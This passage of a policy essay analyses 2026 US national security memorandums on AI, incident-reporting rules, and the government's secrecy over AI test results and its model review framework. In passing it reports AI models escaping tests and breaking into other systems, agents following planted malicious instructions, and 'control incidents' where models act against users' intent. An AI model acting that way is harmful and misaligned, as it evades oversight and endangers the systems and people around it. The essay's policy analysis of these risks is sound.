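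The Act was therefore still in force on December 5, 2026, with six days left. A longer renewal had stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible for it, insisted on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defense bill instead.

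## The June 2026 national security memorandums

Executive Order 14409 dealt mainly with what developers might show the government before releasing a model. On June 5, three days after signing it, Trump signed NSPM-11, which governs how defense and intelligence agencies adopt and secure AI. It is mainly meant to get the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and only a few of its clauses concern information about risks. On June 12 he signed NSPM-12, which sets stricter rules on a narrower subject, the security of the government's most sensitive computers.

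### What NSPM-11 asks agencies to share

NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", its term for the Pentagon, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced American AI. The clause names distillation attacks as a threat but names no country. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* interpreted the clause as aimed at China.

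A partnership may include sharing threat intelligence. Agencies may also run joint red-team exercises with a company, help it vet employees, do security research it could not do alone, help protect its data centers, and give it the kind of technical support that defense contractors get.

Both the company and the NSA could gain from this. A company under a distillation attack may see thousands of accounts sending its model oddly systematic questions without knowing who controls them. The NSA may know that a foreign service does. If they share this information, the company can block the accounts and the NSA can learn from the questions what the foreign service wants. In the power grid case, the company's engineers would know how to draw out the model's full capabilities, and the NSA's specialists would know how foreign hackers attack utilities, so a joint exercise would be more likely to reveal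 the danger than a test by either alone. The memorandum does not specify who else would learn the result.

Section 4(e) covers analysis of foreign AI, from chips to applications, and of foreign AI policies that threaten American "strategic competitiveness". The State Department must develop a strategy for sharing this analysis with allies "as appropriate", but has no deadline. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, predicts that the findings will be used to label foreign AI as risky and rally allies against it. This is plausible because the clause concerns economic rivalry as well as military threats. The clause does not mention sharing the findings with American companies, so a company would have to rely on a partnership under section 4(c) to receive them.

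Section 4(f) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA until October 3 to start exchanges of data and models across separate networks. The exchanges are for "mission applications", so their purpose is to help agencies use AI, not to warn one another about it. For example, if an Air Force unit adapted a model to read satellite images, the Army could use that model instead of building its own. Agencies could still share warnings through an exchange if each model came with a record of its tests and known weaknesses, but the public text does not require such a record.

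Section 5(e) required the Pentagon, the intelligence director and the NSA to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with guidance on basic security practices. They had to coordinate it with Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury and submit it for White House review before publication. Section 5(f) required common methods for testing AI, at the appropriate classification level. Both were due on October 3.

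Common methods matter because two agencies can test the same model and get very different scores. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on 20% of attempts. An agency that gives it one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%, while an agency that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89% (1 − 0.8^10), if the attempts are independent. An official who saw only the two scores might conclude that one agency had tested a much more dangerous model. With a common method, an agency could also rely on another's test instead of repeating it, but only if it received the results, and section 5(f) does not require anyone to send them.

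Agencies may learn about AI risks through Section 2(c), although the clause has a different purpose. It requires them to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that found a dangerous weakness in a deployed model would therefore have to tell the agency it supplies before making a major repair. That agency would get an early warning, but waiting for approval could delay the repair. Other agencies using the same model might not be told unless their own contracts had a similar clause.

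### Waivers for barred companies

Section 3(b) requires ending contracts and subcontracts with companies that repeatedly flout the memorandum's policies. Strict enforcement could cut off a useful source of information, because a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may still have one of the most capable models, and foreign intelligence services may be trying to steal it.

Agency heads may therefore set up a process for granting exceptions of up to a year. The White House lists "test and evaluation arrangements" and "threat intelligence sharing" among the possible reasons for an exception. An agency head who grants one must personally report it in writing to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days. The NSA could use this process to keep testing a barred company's model or warning the company about attempts to copy the model.

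Fudan University connects the waivers to the NSA's continued use of Mythos Preview during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The administration wanted to punish Anthropic, but its own analysts found the model hard to give up. A waiver lets the administration punish the company and keep using the model.

Waivers are a limited way to keep companies and agencies sharing information. Agency heads do not have to create a waiver process, and they can decline to renew an exception. The risk of non-renewal could make a company more cooperative or more careful about what it admits. But the clause ends only contracts, so a barred company could still call the NSA to report an alarming test result, and the NSA would not obviously need a waiver to listen. An agency would need a waiver mainly when sharing depends on a contract, such as one for running the company's model on a classified network.

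### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

The table compares the public texts of the two memorandums.

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of commercial frontier models | AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests; NSA and Energy develop classified ones | No lead agency; Pentagon, NSA and intelligence director write common test methods |
| Test results | Agencies send them to the institute within 30 days | No stated duty |
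| Warning a developer that its model is dangerous | Through the institute | No stated channel; partnerships may include threat intelligence |
| Risks found in contractors' AI | Pentagon and intelligence director develop policies for sharing them | No specific clause |
| Intelligence on AI | Review of priorities to spot threats to the American AI industry | Priority for intelligence on foreign AI; strategy for sharing it with allies |
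| Models and data | Guidance on sharing AI resources between agencies | Exchanges across separate networks, due October 3 |
| Coordination between agencies | Group of chief AI officers | No named group |
| Regular reports to the White House | Yearly, on test results and on agencies' progress | None, though agency heads must report each waiver |
| Commerce Department | Among the addressees; its institute is the hub | Neither addressed nor mentioned |
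| Classified annex | Existed at signing | Due September 3 |

The greatest loss is the requirement to send test results to one place. Since June 5, no public directive has required the NSA to tell CAISI if it finds a danger like the one to the power grid. CAISI still has its agreements with developers and its role in the consultations under Executive Order 14409, and it is still industry's main contact, as the commerce secretary decided. But the commerce secretary cannot order the NSA to share a test result.

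This may have changed less in practice than on paper. There is no public evidence that agencies regularly met the 30-day deadline, or that the yearly reports reached the president. NSPM-11 also improves on NSM-25 in one respect: it names four organizations that must offer, by a set date, to help companies protect their technology.

### What the public text leaves out

When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he also ended the mandate of the AI National Security Coordination Group, and the public text of NSPM-11 creates no successor. The administration may have seen no reason to replace a group that had left no public sign of meeting. It may also have wanted the Committee on National Security Systems to take over the group's work. Section 3(c) gave that committee and the White House budget office until September 3 to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements.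 That policy could restore some of the coordination. But the committee deals with systems that agencies run, so it is not an obvious place for an official to report alarming news about an unreleased commercial model.

The omission of the Commerce Department is harder to interpret. Its absence from the list of addressees means little by itself, because the NSA's director is not listed either but has a part in five of the memorandum's tasks. However, the orders in the body do not mention Commerce, NIST or CAISI either. One explanation is that NSPM-11 covers the government's own use of AI, and Trump had dealt with the testing of new commercial models three days earlier. Another is that the White House wanted the security agencies to take over more of the testing, as Michael Kratsios had suggested in 2025. The text fits both explanations. CAISI might also count as part of the national security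 enterprise, since the definition includes any agency that serves "a national security role".

Section 4(c) requires agencies to coordinate their contacts with companies only "when practicable". With four organizations forming partnerships, a developer could receive the same warning several times, or no warning because each agency assumed another had sent it. NSM-25 had reduced that risk by routing warnings about dangerous models through the AI Safety Institute. The looser rule helps in an emergency, because the NSA can warn a company about a theft in progress without first consulting the Energy Department. But the NSA could forget to tell the Energy Department afterwards without clearly breaking the rule.

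The unused definition of "AI incident response" may be left over from a draft that contained a reporting duty, or the drafters may have included it for use in the classified annex or in the guidance due under section 5(e). A reporting duty based on this definition would cover only some of the events that matter, because the definition is limited to worsened performance and lost or leaked data. It would not cover a model that has become good at attacking power grids, since that model is performing better than expected and no data has been lost or leaked.

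The annex could fill some of these gaps, for example by naming a coordinating body, though section 3(d) does not name the official who must issue the annex. It would be less useful for telling companies what warnings to expect, because most of their employees could not read it. Secrecy also makes such orders harder to enforce, because a CISA engineer who has never heard of the annex cannot complain that another agency is ignoring it.

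### The rebuilt Committee on National Security Systems

A week later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* replaced two directives on national security systems, from 1990 and 2022. Unlike NSPM-11, it is addressed to the secretary of commerce and the director of CISA, among many others.

NSPM-12 rebuilds the Committee on National Security Systems, with a chair from the National Security Council staff and four members. The budget office, the Pentagon and the intelligence director each act through a chief information officer, and the NSA's director acts through a deputy. Commerce, CISA and several other organizations may recommend advisers. Every agency that owns or operates a national security system must follow the committee's directives. If officials learned that a new model could break into a certain type of server, the committee could order all these agencies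 to disconnect or repair those servers. Security standards from NIST, which is part of Commerce, set the minimum for these systems unless the committee decides otherwise, so Commerce has some influence over them without having a seat.

The committee's secretariat must maintain a place on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks where system owners can work together and read its guidance. This could help warnings reach people on all three, though the secretariat would have to write a version for each network that its users are allowed to see.

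The NSA's director is the "national manager" for these systems and can issue emergency directives when a serious threat appears. The director assesses the systems' security across the government on the committee's behalf, tells agencies about threats and weaknesses, and can ask them for the information needed to do this. NSA staff can examine another agency's system for weaknesses, but only after telling that agency's chief information officer.

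MeriTalk's report that NSPM-12 expands the NSA's oversight role is only partly true. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022), signed by Biden, had already let the NSA director issue emergency directives and, in coordination with the defense secretary and the intelligence director, binding orders outside emergencies. NSPM-12 gives the power to issue non-emergency orders to the committee, where the NSA is one of four members. The agency will probably keep a good deal of influence there because it supplies the secretariat's staff.

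Biden's directive also contained a useful rule on sharing that does not appear in NSPM-12. It required the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security to set up procedures for immediately sharing their cybersecurity directives with each other. Each then had to decide whether to adopt the other's measures and report its decision to the national security adviser within seven days. If the NSA ordered military networks to fix a flaw that an AI model had found, Homeland Security would learn that civilian networks might have the same flaw. NSPM-12 only allows the NSA's director to work with CISA. The older procedures may have survived the committee's review of existing policies, but the presidential directive that required them is no longer in force.

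### When agencies must report incidents

Biden's directive already required agencies to tell the NSA's director about any known or suspected break-in to a national security system. NSPM-12 aims to make the reports consistent enough to give officials a picture of the whole government. It sets out three steps, which would have the following deadlines if each took its full 60 days:

1. By August 11, the NSA's director recommends reporting standards to the committee, including how serious an incident must be before an agency has to report it.
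2. By about October 10, the committee adds the recommendations to its rules, "as appropriate".
3. By about December 9, agencies change their own policies to match and ensure that they report the incidents covered.

The start of the final 60 days is unclear. Under section 6(c)(iii), they run from the release of the standards "described in section 6(c)(i)", but that clause covers the NSA director's recommendations. Read literally, this would require agencies to finish by October 10, the day the committee's own rules are due. The December date makes more sense, because otherwise agencies would have to adopt standards that the committee could still change.

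The full process takes 180 days, twice as long as NSM-8 allowed for writing reporting procedures. Trump rescinded NSM-8 immediately, so for about six months the old presidential requirement to report was gone and the new rules were incomplete. The gap was probably smaller in practice, because the committee had 90 days to decide which policies based on NSM-8 to keep, and agencies still had their own incident policies.

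Agencies may report to either the NSA's director or the chief information officer of the Pentagon, the intelligence community or the federal government. An intelligence agency could therefore report a break-in only to the intelligence community's chief information officer, and the NSA would learn of it only if the new standards required the report to be shared or that officer chose to share it.

Agencies also have to know which of their computers the rules cover. According to Nextgov's *NSPM-12* (2026), an opinion article, the honest answer inside most large agencies is "we think we have a handle on it". Some systems came from reorganized departments, and others are older than the modern classification rules. NSPM-12 requires a yearly inventory that must at least count an agency's systems and show how many are national security systems. NSM-8 had already ordered agencies in 2022 to draw up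 an inventory within 90 days, so if the article is right, the earlier order did not solve the problem.

### Why a laboratory's finding falls outside these rules

The reporting rules in section 6(c) cover incidents on or affecting national security systems. A private laboratory's computers are not normally national security systems, but the memorandum also covers contractors that operate such systems for an agency, according to the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). An AI company could therefore have duties for a classified network it runs for the Pentagon but none for the research cluster where it tests its newest model.

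Variations on the power grid case show which incidents NSPM-12 covers. If hackers used the model to break into a Pentagon network, the Pentagon would have to report the attack if it was serious enough. If they used it to black out a city, NSPM-12 would not apply unless the blackout also affected a national security system. If the model escaped from a test and broke into an intelligence agency's computers, the agency would have to report the break-in, but the memorandum would not require the company to explain how the model escaped. If the company's staff only discovered that the model could attack a grid, there would be no incident, because no attack had taken place.

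The same would be true if the NSA made the discovery while testing the model on its own classified network. The test would take place on a national security system but would not harm it. Senator Mark Warner's account of Mythos breaking into classified systems is a harder case. If the NSA authorized the test, the break-in might not count as an incident, even though it revealed serious weaknesses.

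The White House memorandum requires the NSA director to share information about threats to national security systems, and it allows an emergency directive before an attack occurs. Knowledge that a new model could defeat a common defense would probably be enough to order agencies to strengthen that defense. But a company would first have to tell the NSA, which NSPM-12 does not require. The directive also would not apply to an ordinary utility.

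Guidance now addresses some of the remaining gaps. On October 20, the NSA (2026) joined CAISI, CISA and others in recommending ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models. The practices are meant to help organizations contain and report "control incidents", in which a model takes significant actions that its user did not intend, such as breaking into a computer or copying sensitive data to an outside system. The agencies strongly encourage companies to follow the guidance, but it is voluntary. It also deals only with what a model has done, so a company could follow all ten practices without disclosing an ability that no one had yet misused.

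### The administration's case and its critics

*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, argued that NSM-25 was outdated, had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and had left troops dependent on single suppliers. It cited the Pentagon's agreements in May with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks. This is a reasonable argument for buying from more companies, and agencies that work with many companies' models should also learn more about how those models fail.

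Biden's memorandum does not seem to have caused the dependence on suppliers for which it was criticized. The copy of NSM-25 in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) includes an instruction to recommend buying rules that would give the government access to a wide range of AI systems. The dependence itself was real, judging by how hard some agencies found it to stop using Anthropic's models.

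The administration argues that NSPM-12 is needed because weak civilian computers endanger military secrets. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) promises that national security systems at civilian agencies will get protection comparable to the Pentagon's, with the budget office overseeing most of those agencies. This addresses a real problem, because an intruder looking for a secret will prefer the least protected network that holds it. According to ExecutiveBiz, Baidwan, a former Homeland Security information security chief who is now an executive at Knox, called the memorandum the most significant change in decades to how the government runs the security of these systems.

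EPIC, a privacy group, made the main civil liberties objection to NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It wrote that Trump had rescinded the Biden framework's bans and risk checks without replacing them. It also pointed out that parts of the memorandum refer to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution protects many noncitizens too.

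EPIC published its criticism four days after the signing, almost three months before the deadline for the new policy on AI in national security systems. That policy could restore some of the checks, but until then agencies had lost those common rules and the framework's reporting requirements. As for noncitizens, another sentence in section 2(d) requires all use of AI to respect constitutional protections, which a president could not remove by memorandum anyway. The wording could still lead an analyst to take less care with a noncitizen's data.

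Some supporters of AI safeguards liked the memorandum better. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the order to update military AI policies and the plans to recruit more technical experts (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the memorandum marks a decisive shift toward putting fast adoption ahead of careful governance.

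Two former officials gave more mixed assessments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, previously the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the government was using contracts and cooperation to gain some control over technology that it depends on but did not build and cannot replace. Threat intelligence is part of what it offers companies in return. He therefore did not regard the memorandum as simple deregulation.

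This explains well why section 4(c) appears in a memorandum about adopting AI. But if warnings are part of a bargain, a company that does not sell to the government may be less likely to get one. That would be a mistake, because a stolen copy of its model can do just as much harm.

Nguyen also contrasted Biden's use of a civilian standards body for voluntary tests with Trump's decision to bring testing inside the national security agencies. This fairly describes NSPM-11, though CAISI kept its own testing agreements. He thought the new standard for AI systems was precise but would be only as good as the government's ability to check it, which requires people, computing power and money. The memorandum makes its planned test range depend on funding from Congress.

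The other former official, Michael Horowitz, worked on defense policy at the Pentagon. He saw considerable continuity with the Biden administration's approach, especially in holding commanders responsible for how they use AI. He was more worried about whether officials would respect the limits they had set for themselves.

Nguyen and Horowitz both wanted Congress to play a larger role. Nguyen proposed writing the memorandum's main safeguards into the annual defense and intelligence bills and funding independent evaluations. Horowitz, however, noted growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets. According to The Next Web, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed.

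## The June 2026 halt to public test reports, and the case for and against secrecy

CAISI used to publish some of what it learned from testing AI models. It stopped in June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House has also kept secret the framework officials use to review new models before release.

### What the White House stopped

On June 9 Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's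 AI agenda.

The direction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Competition over who controls this work may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal considered the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Journal described a pause, but it has lasted almost six months. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). There is no public sign that CAISI has released a new model evaluation since June. Officials finished the framework in the summer, so waiting for it can no longer explain the silence. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with the Pentagon's chief information officer (DiMolfetta,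 *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026), but it has not announced any change in the policy.

CAISI still publishes work on methods, so outsiders can learn how it thinks testers should work, but not what its own testers found. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). In November CAISI asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

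The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Developers presumably still get feedback on their own models, since their agreements provide for it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials there could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hoped the connection would bring the center more money and attention. The center has no permanent head to argue for publishing. Collin Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST is filling in.

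### Who has seen the framework

On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went over the framework with company staff at the White House. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended. However, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. Companies that weren't invited had to rely on press reports.

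The best of those reports is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites several people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a finished model gives more accurate results than testing an early version but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

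The framework excludes open models, and under one clause nothing in it restricts them after their release. The exclusion covers the Chinese open models that most worry US officials. Some American companies that publish their models' weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model at all, and feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security storage with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, a restriction that would heavily burden companies that use their unreleased models every day. It could also mean government employees. A developer deciding whether to take part can find out which only by asking officials.

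### The records the government withheld

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. More than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

The parties reached an agreement in September, but on October 30 the government withheld every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account on a little-known website that links to the government's letter, lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

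- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government offered as its record on the program's legal authority
- 46 pages of messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, identifying the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release

The framework's date on the list supports the official's claim that it was finished on time. The messages are evidence that officials were approving trusted partners by late June, five weeks before the framework was finished. The messages may have concerned GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched on July 9 after working closely with the government. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists, so developers seem to have had a large part in choosing them.

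The grounds for withholding the framework are harder to accept than those for withholding the customer lists. One was Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information. But in August the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified, saying in defense of keeping it private that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" something to everyone. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the framework later. Obama's classification order allows officials to classify a document even after someone requests it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. Classifying the framework would also make it awkward to use, because the company employees who have to follow it would need clearances.

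The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects information that companies give the government. That protection fits a list of customers much better than rules that officials wrote themselves. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### What secrecy protects

In the power grid case, if CAISI announced that a certain model could take over a certain make of controller in eight out of ten attempts, hackers would know which model to use and which utilities to look for. The same announcement would help a foreign government decide which company's weights to steal.

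The reports CAISI published were much less dangerous. Its September 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. A hacker might conclude that businesses using DeepSeek are easier targets, but anyone can learn that by downloading the model and testing it. The businesses gain more from the warning, because many of them would never run such a test.

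The risk that developers will game the test is a strong reason to keep its tasks secret, a weaker reason to hide the threshold, and no reason to hide the rules for taking part. Bar examiners, for example, keep their questions secret but publish the passing score.

Companies may share more if they trust officials to keep the information confidential. A developer would probably not share its customer list if rivals could request a copy, and a bank would not want the public to know that it had early access to a powerful hacking tool. But this does not explain why CAISI stopped publishing test reports on Chinese models, since their developers have told it nothing in confidence.

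Intelligence sources need the most protection. If the NSA watched a foreign military unit rehearse an attack on the grid and built a test from the unit's methods, publishing the test could let the unit recognize its own work and find out how the NSA had been watching. The classified benchmark probably contains such material. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, used public benchmarks.

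The White House therefore has a good case for hiding the NSA's test tasks and the details of unfixed weaknesses, but it has not made a public case for hiding a comparison of Chinese models or the instructions for joining a voluntary program.

### Who goes without

Most of the people who would have to defend the grid have no security clearance. An engineer at a rural electric cooperative cannot read a classified assessment, and the executive order provides for sharing such assessments only with developers and researchers. CISA could turn the assessment into advice that the engineer can use, but it now has fewer people for this work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that the administration had also forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials.

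Agencies can lose information too. An agency with no part in the benchmark might have used CAISI's public reports to choose a model to buy. Without them, it may not know which findings to ask for.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in the tests. Unless testers describe their method, for example, readers can't tell whether two agencies gave a model different numbers of attempts. In a more serious case, Nolan reported in August that a contractor's misconfigured test had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then broke into another company's service. While CAISI has stopped publishing test reports, Britain's AI Security Institute is working with outside researchers to make benchmark results reproducible. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes this work.

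American allies were waiting to see the framework in August, and Axios could not establish whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. The allies' power grids run much of the same software as American ones, and their hospitals and banks use the same AI models. Britain can test models itself, but few other allies have an institute with comparable access. Attackers could also reach American networks through an ally that learns of a danger late.

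Congress has had to make decisions without seeing how the program works. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) pointed out that legislators might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew the legal protections that the government says Gold Eagle requires. The group had asked for the terms on which companies take part in the clearinghouse, which would show what those protections were for. The records the government listed in October included no such terms.

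Complaints came from the president's own party as well as from Democrats. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise and acknowledged the risk that adversaries would steal technology (Senator Budd's office, 2026). But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Fortune that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

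Publishing the rules would also let the public check that officials apply them fairly. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, wrote for Protect Democracy that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. This overstates what a voluntary framework can do, although the export control directive against Anthropic showed that the government has other ways to stop a release. The worry about favoritism is more convincing, because early access to a covered model is valuable, the administration has punished one developer over contract terms, and outsiders cannot see how it treats that developer's competitors. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

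### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA spies on foreign computers and protects American ones, and these jobs require opposite responses to a software flaw. If the agency finds a flaw in a controller that both American and Russian utilities use, it can use that flaw to spy on the Russian grid only while the American grid stays exposed.

In 2013 an expert group appointed by Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. The NSA instead combined its defensive and offensive work more closely in 2016. There are good arguments for this. People who attack networks know which weaknesses matter, and the NSA does sometimes disclose flaws it could have exploited. In January 2020, for example, it reported a serious flaw in Windows to Microsoft and let the company publicly credit the agency.

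The government manages the conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public must submit it to a review board. The board includes the NSA and the CIA, but also Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. Members have five business days to claim an interest in the flaw, then debate whether to tell the software's maker. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider every year.

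The danger of keeping flaws secret became obvious in 2017, the year the charter came out. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows. The agency had reportedly used the tool for more than five years. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed it.

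A 2019 law requires a yearly public count of the flaws that agencies have disclosed, and the count for 2023 was 39. The board had earlier decided to keep ten of those secret, which is good evidence that the yearly reconsideration has some effect. The count does not include the flaws still held in secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate what share it discloses.

AI strains this process because a model might find thousands of flaws too quickly for a board that disclosed 39 in a year to debate each one. The process also makes an exception for agreements with partners. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then did not submit the method for review because it had not bought the rights to the details. The nondisclosure terms that the NSA signs to get early access to a model could in principle also keep the flaws that the model finds out of review,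 but those terms are in the unpublished framework.

No comparable process exists for test results. If the NSA learned that a new model could attack the grid, its hackers might want to use the model against foreign grids before anyone improved the defenses. Explaining the danger publicly would make those attacks harder. No public rule requires the NSA to bring the decision about disclosure to a board where CISA and the Energy Department vote. The charter would be a reasonable starting point for such a rule, particularly its preference for disclosure and its yearly reconsideration. A new board should probably have a different secretariat, because the NSA runs the existing one.

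### How a longer list of readers changes the risk

Officials who restrict a finding often have a simple calculation in mind, illustrated here with an invented risk figure. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the finding in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that none of n recipients leaks it that year is 0.995^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.995^n.

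| Recipients | Over three months | Over one year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 12% | 39% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 99% | over 99% |

Ten trustworthy people can probably keep a secret for a year, and a thousand equally trustworthy people almost certainly cannot.

The 39% in the table assumes that each recipient's chance of leaking is independent of the others', which is not true in practice. If all hundred recipients read the finding on the same server, and a break-in there is the only realistic way for it to get out, the yearly risk for the whole group is 0.5%. If no two of them would ever leak in the same year, it is 50%. A yearly risk of 0.5% per person is compatible with any group risk in that range.

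Each person's chance of leaking can also change as the list grows. People on a long list may take less care because a leak would be harder to trace to them. Recipients also forward what they receive. The list may also leave out the people who matter most. Jack Teixeira had access because he maintained the network, and Chelsea Manning had access because the network was open to far more people than needed it. Better control of the network might reduce the risk more than removing fifty utility engineers from the list.

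The calculation also leaves out the harm done by not telling people. Suppose a leak of the grid finding would do 100 units of harm. Going from ten recipients to a hundred raises the yearly risk of a leak by about 34.5 percentage points, which adds about 34.5 units of expected harm. If the 90 new recipients are utilities, telling them is better than secrecy only if the warning prevents more than about 0.38 units of expected harm per utility on average.

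The answer depends heavily on how long a leak would stay harmful. If the utilities can fix the problem in three months, after which a leak does little harm, the longer list adds only about 10.5 units, and the break-even point falls to about 0.12. A leak also matters less if attackers would soon have discovered the danger themselves, perhaps by using a similar model.

Nobody knows the real figures, but officials have a reason to err toward secrecy anyway. An official who shares a finding that later leaks may lose their career, but if a utility suffers a blackout because nobody warned it, investigators may never find out which official could have warned it.

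### Summaries, delays and cleared reviewers

The government could publish some of what it knows, most easily as an unclassified summary. Intelligence agencies have long written reports with a "tear line", below which the text is safe to give to people with lower clearances or none. A warning could be useful to utilities without naming the model, the developer or the test. It would only need to tell them that AI models can now exploit a certain kind of controller, and that they should take it off the office network and install the patch this week.

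Readers of a summary have to trust the person who wrote it. An official could describe a poor result as "areas for improvement", and nobody without a clearance could object. Summaries are therefore better for telling defenders what to do than for showing the public whether the tests are any good. The framework would be easy to summarize, since the executive order already lists the subjects it must cover. The government says it cannot reasonably separate out any part of the framework's seven pages for release, which is hard to believe when officials have already described them to a group of companies.

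CAISI could withhold a result while developers and utilities respond, then publish the score and the method so that others could check them. Software researchers already delay publication in this way. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

If the lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro also holds for hacking, criminals could download a model with a given ability roughly eight months after the first American developer had one. A test report delayed by a year would therefore reach many defenders too late. A six-month delay would be safer, with an exception for flaws in industrial equipment that operators cannot patch quickly. The normal ten-year period for classified documents is far too long.

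Some material, such as the NSA's test tasks, should stay secret for as long as the NSA uses it. The government could bring in outside experts with security clearances to review it, as it has done for decades with JASON, a group of academic scientists who study classified technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies. Reviewers could check whether the benchmark measures real hacking ability, whether the threshold is sensible and whether the NSA applies it equally to every company. They could then publish a short unclassified opinion.

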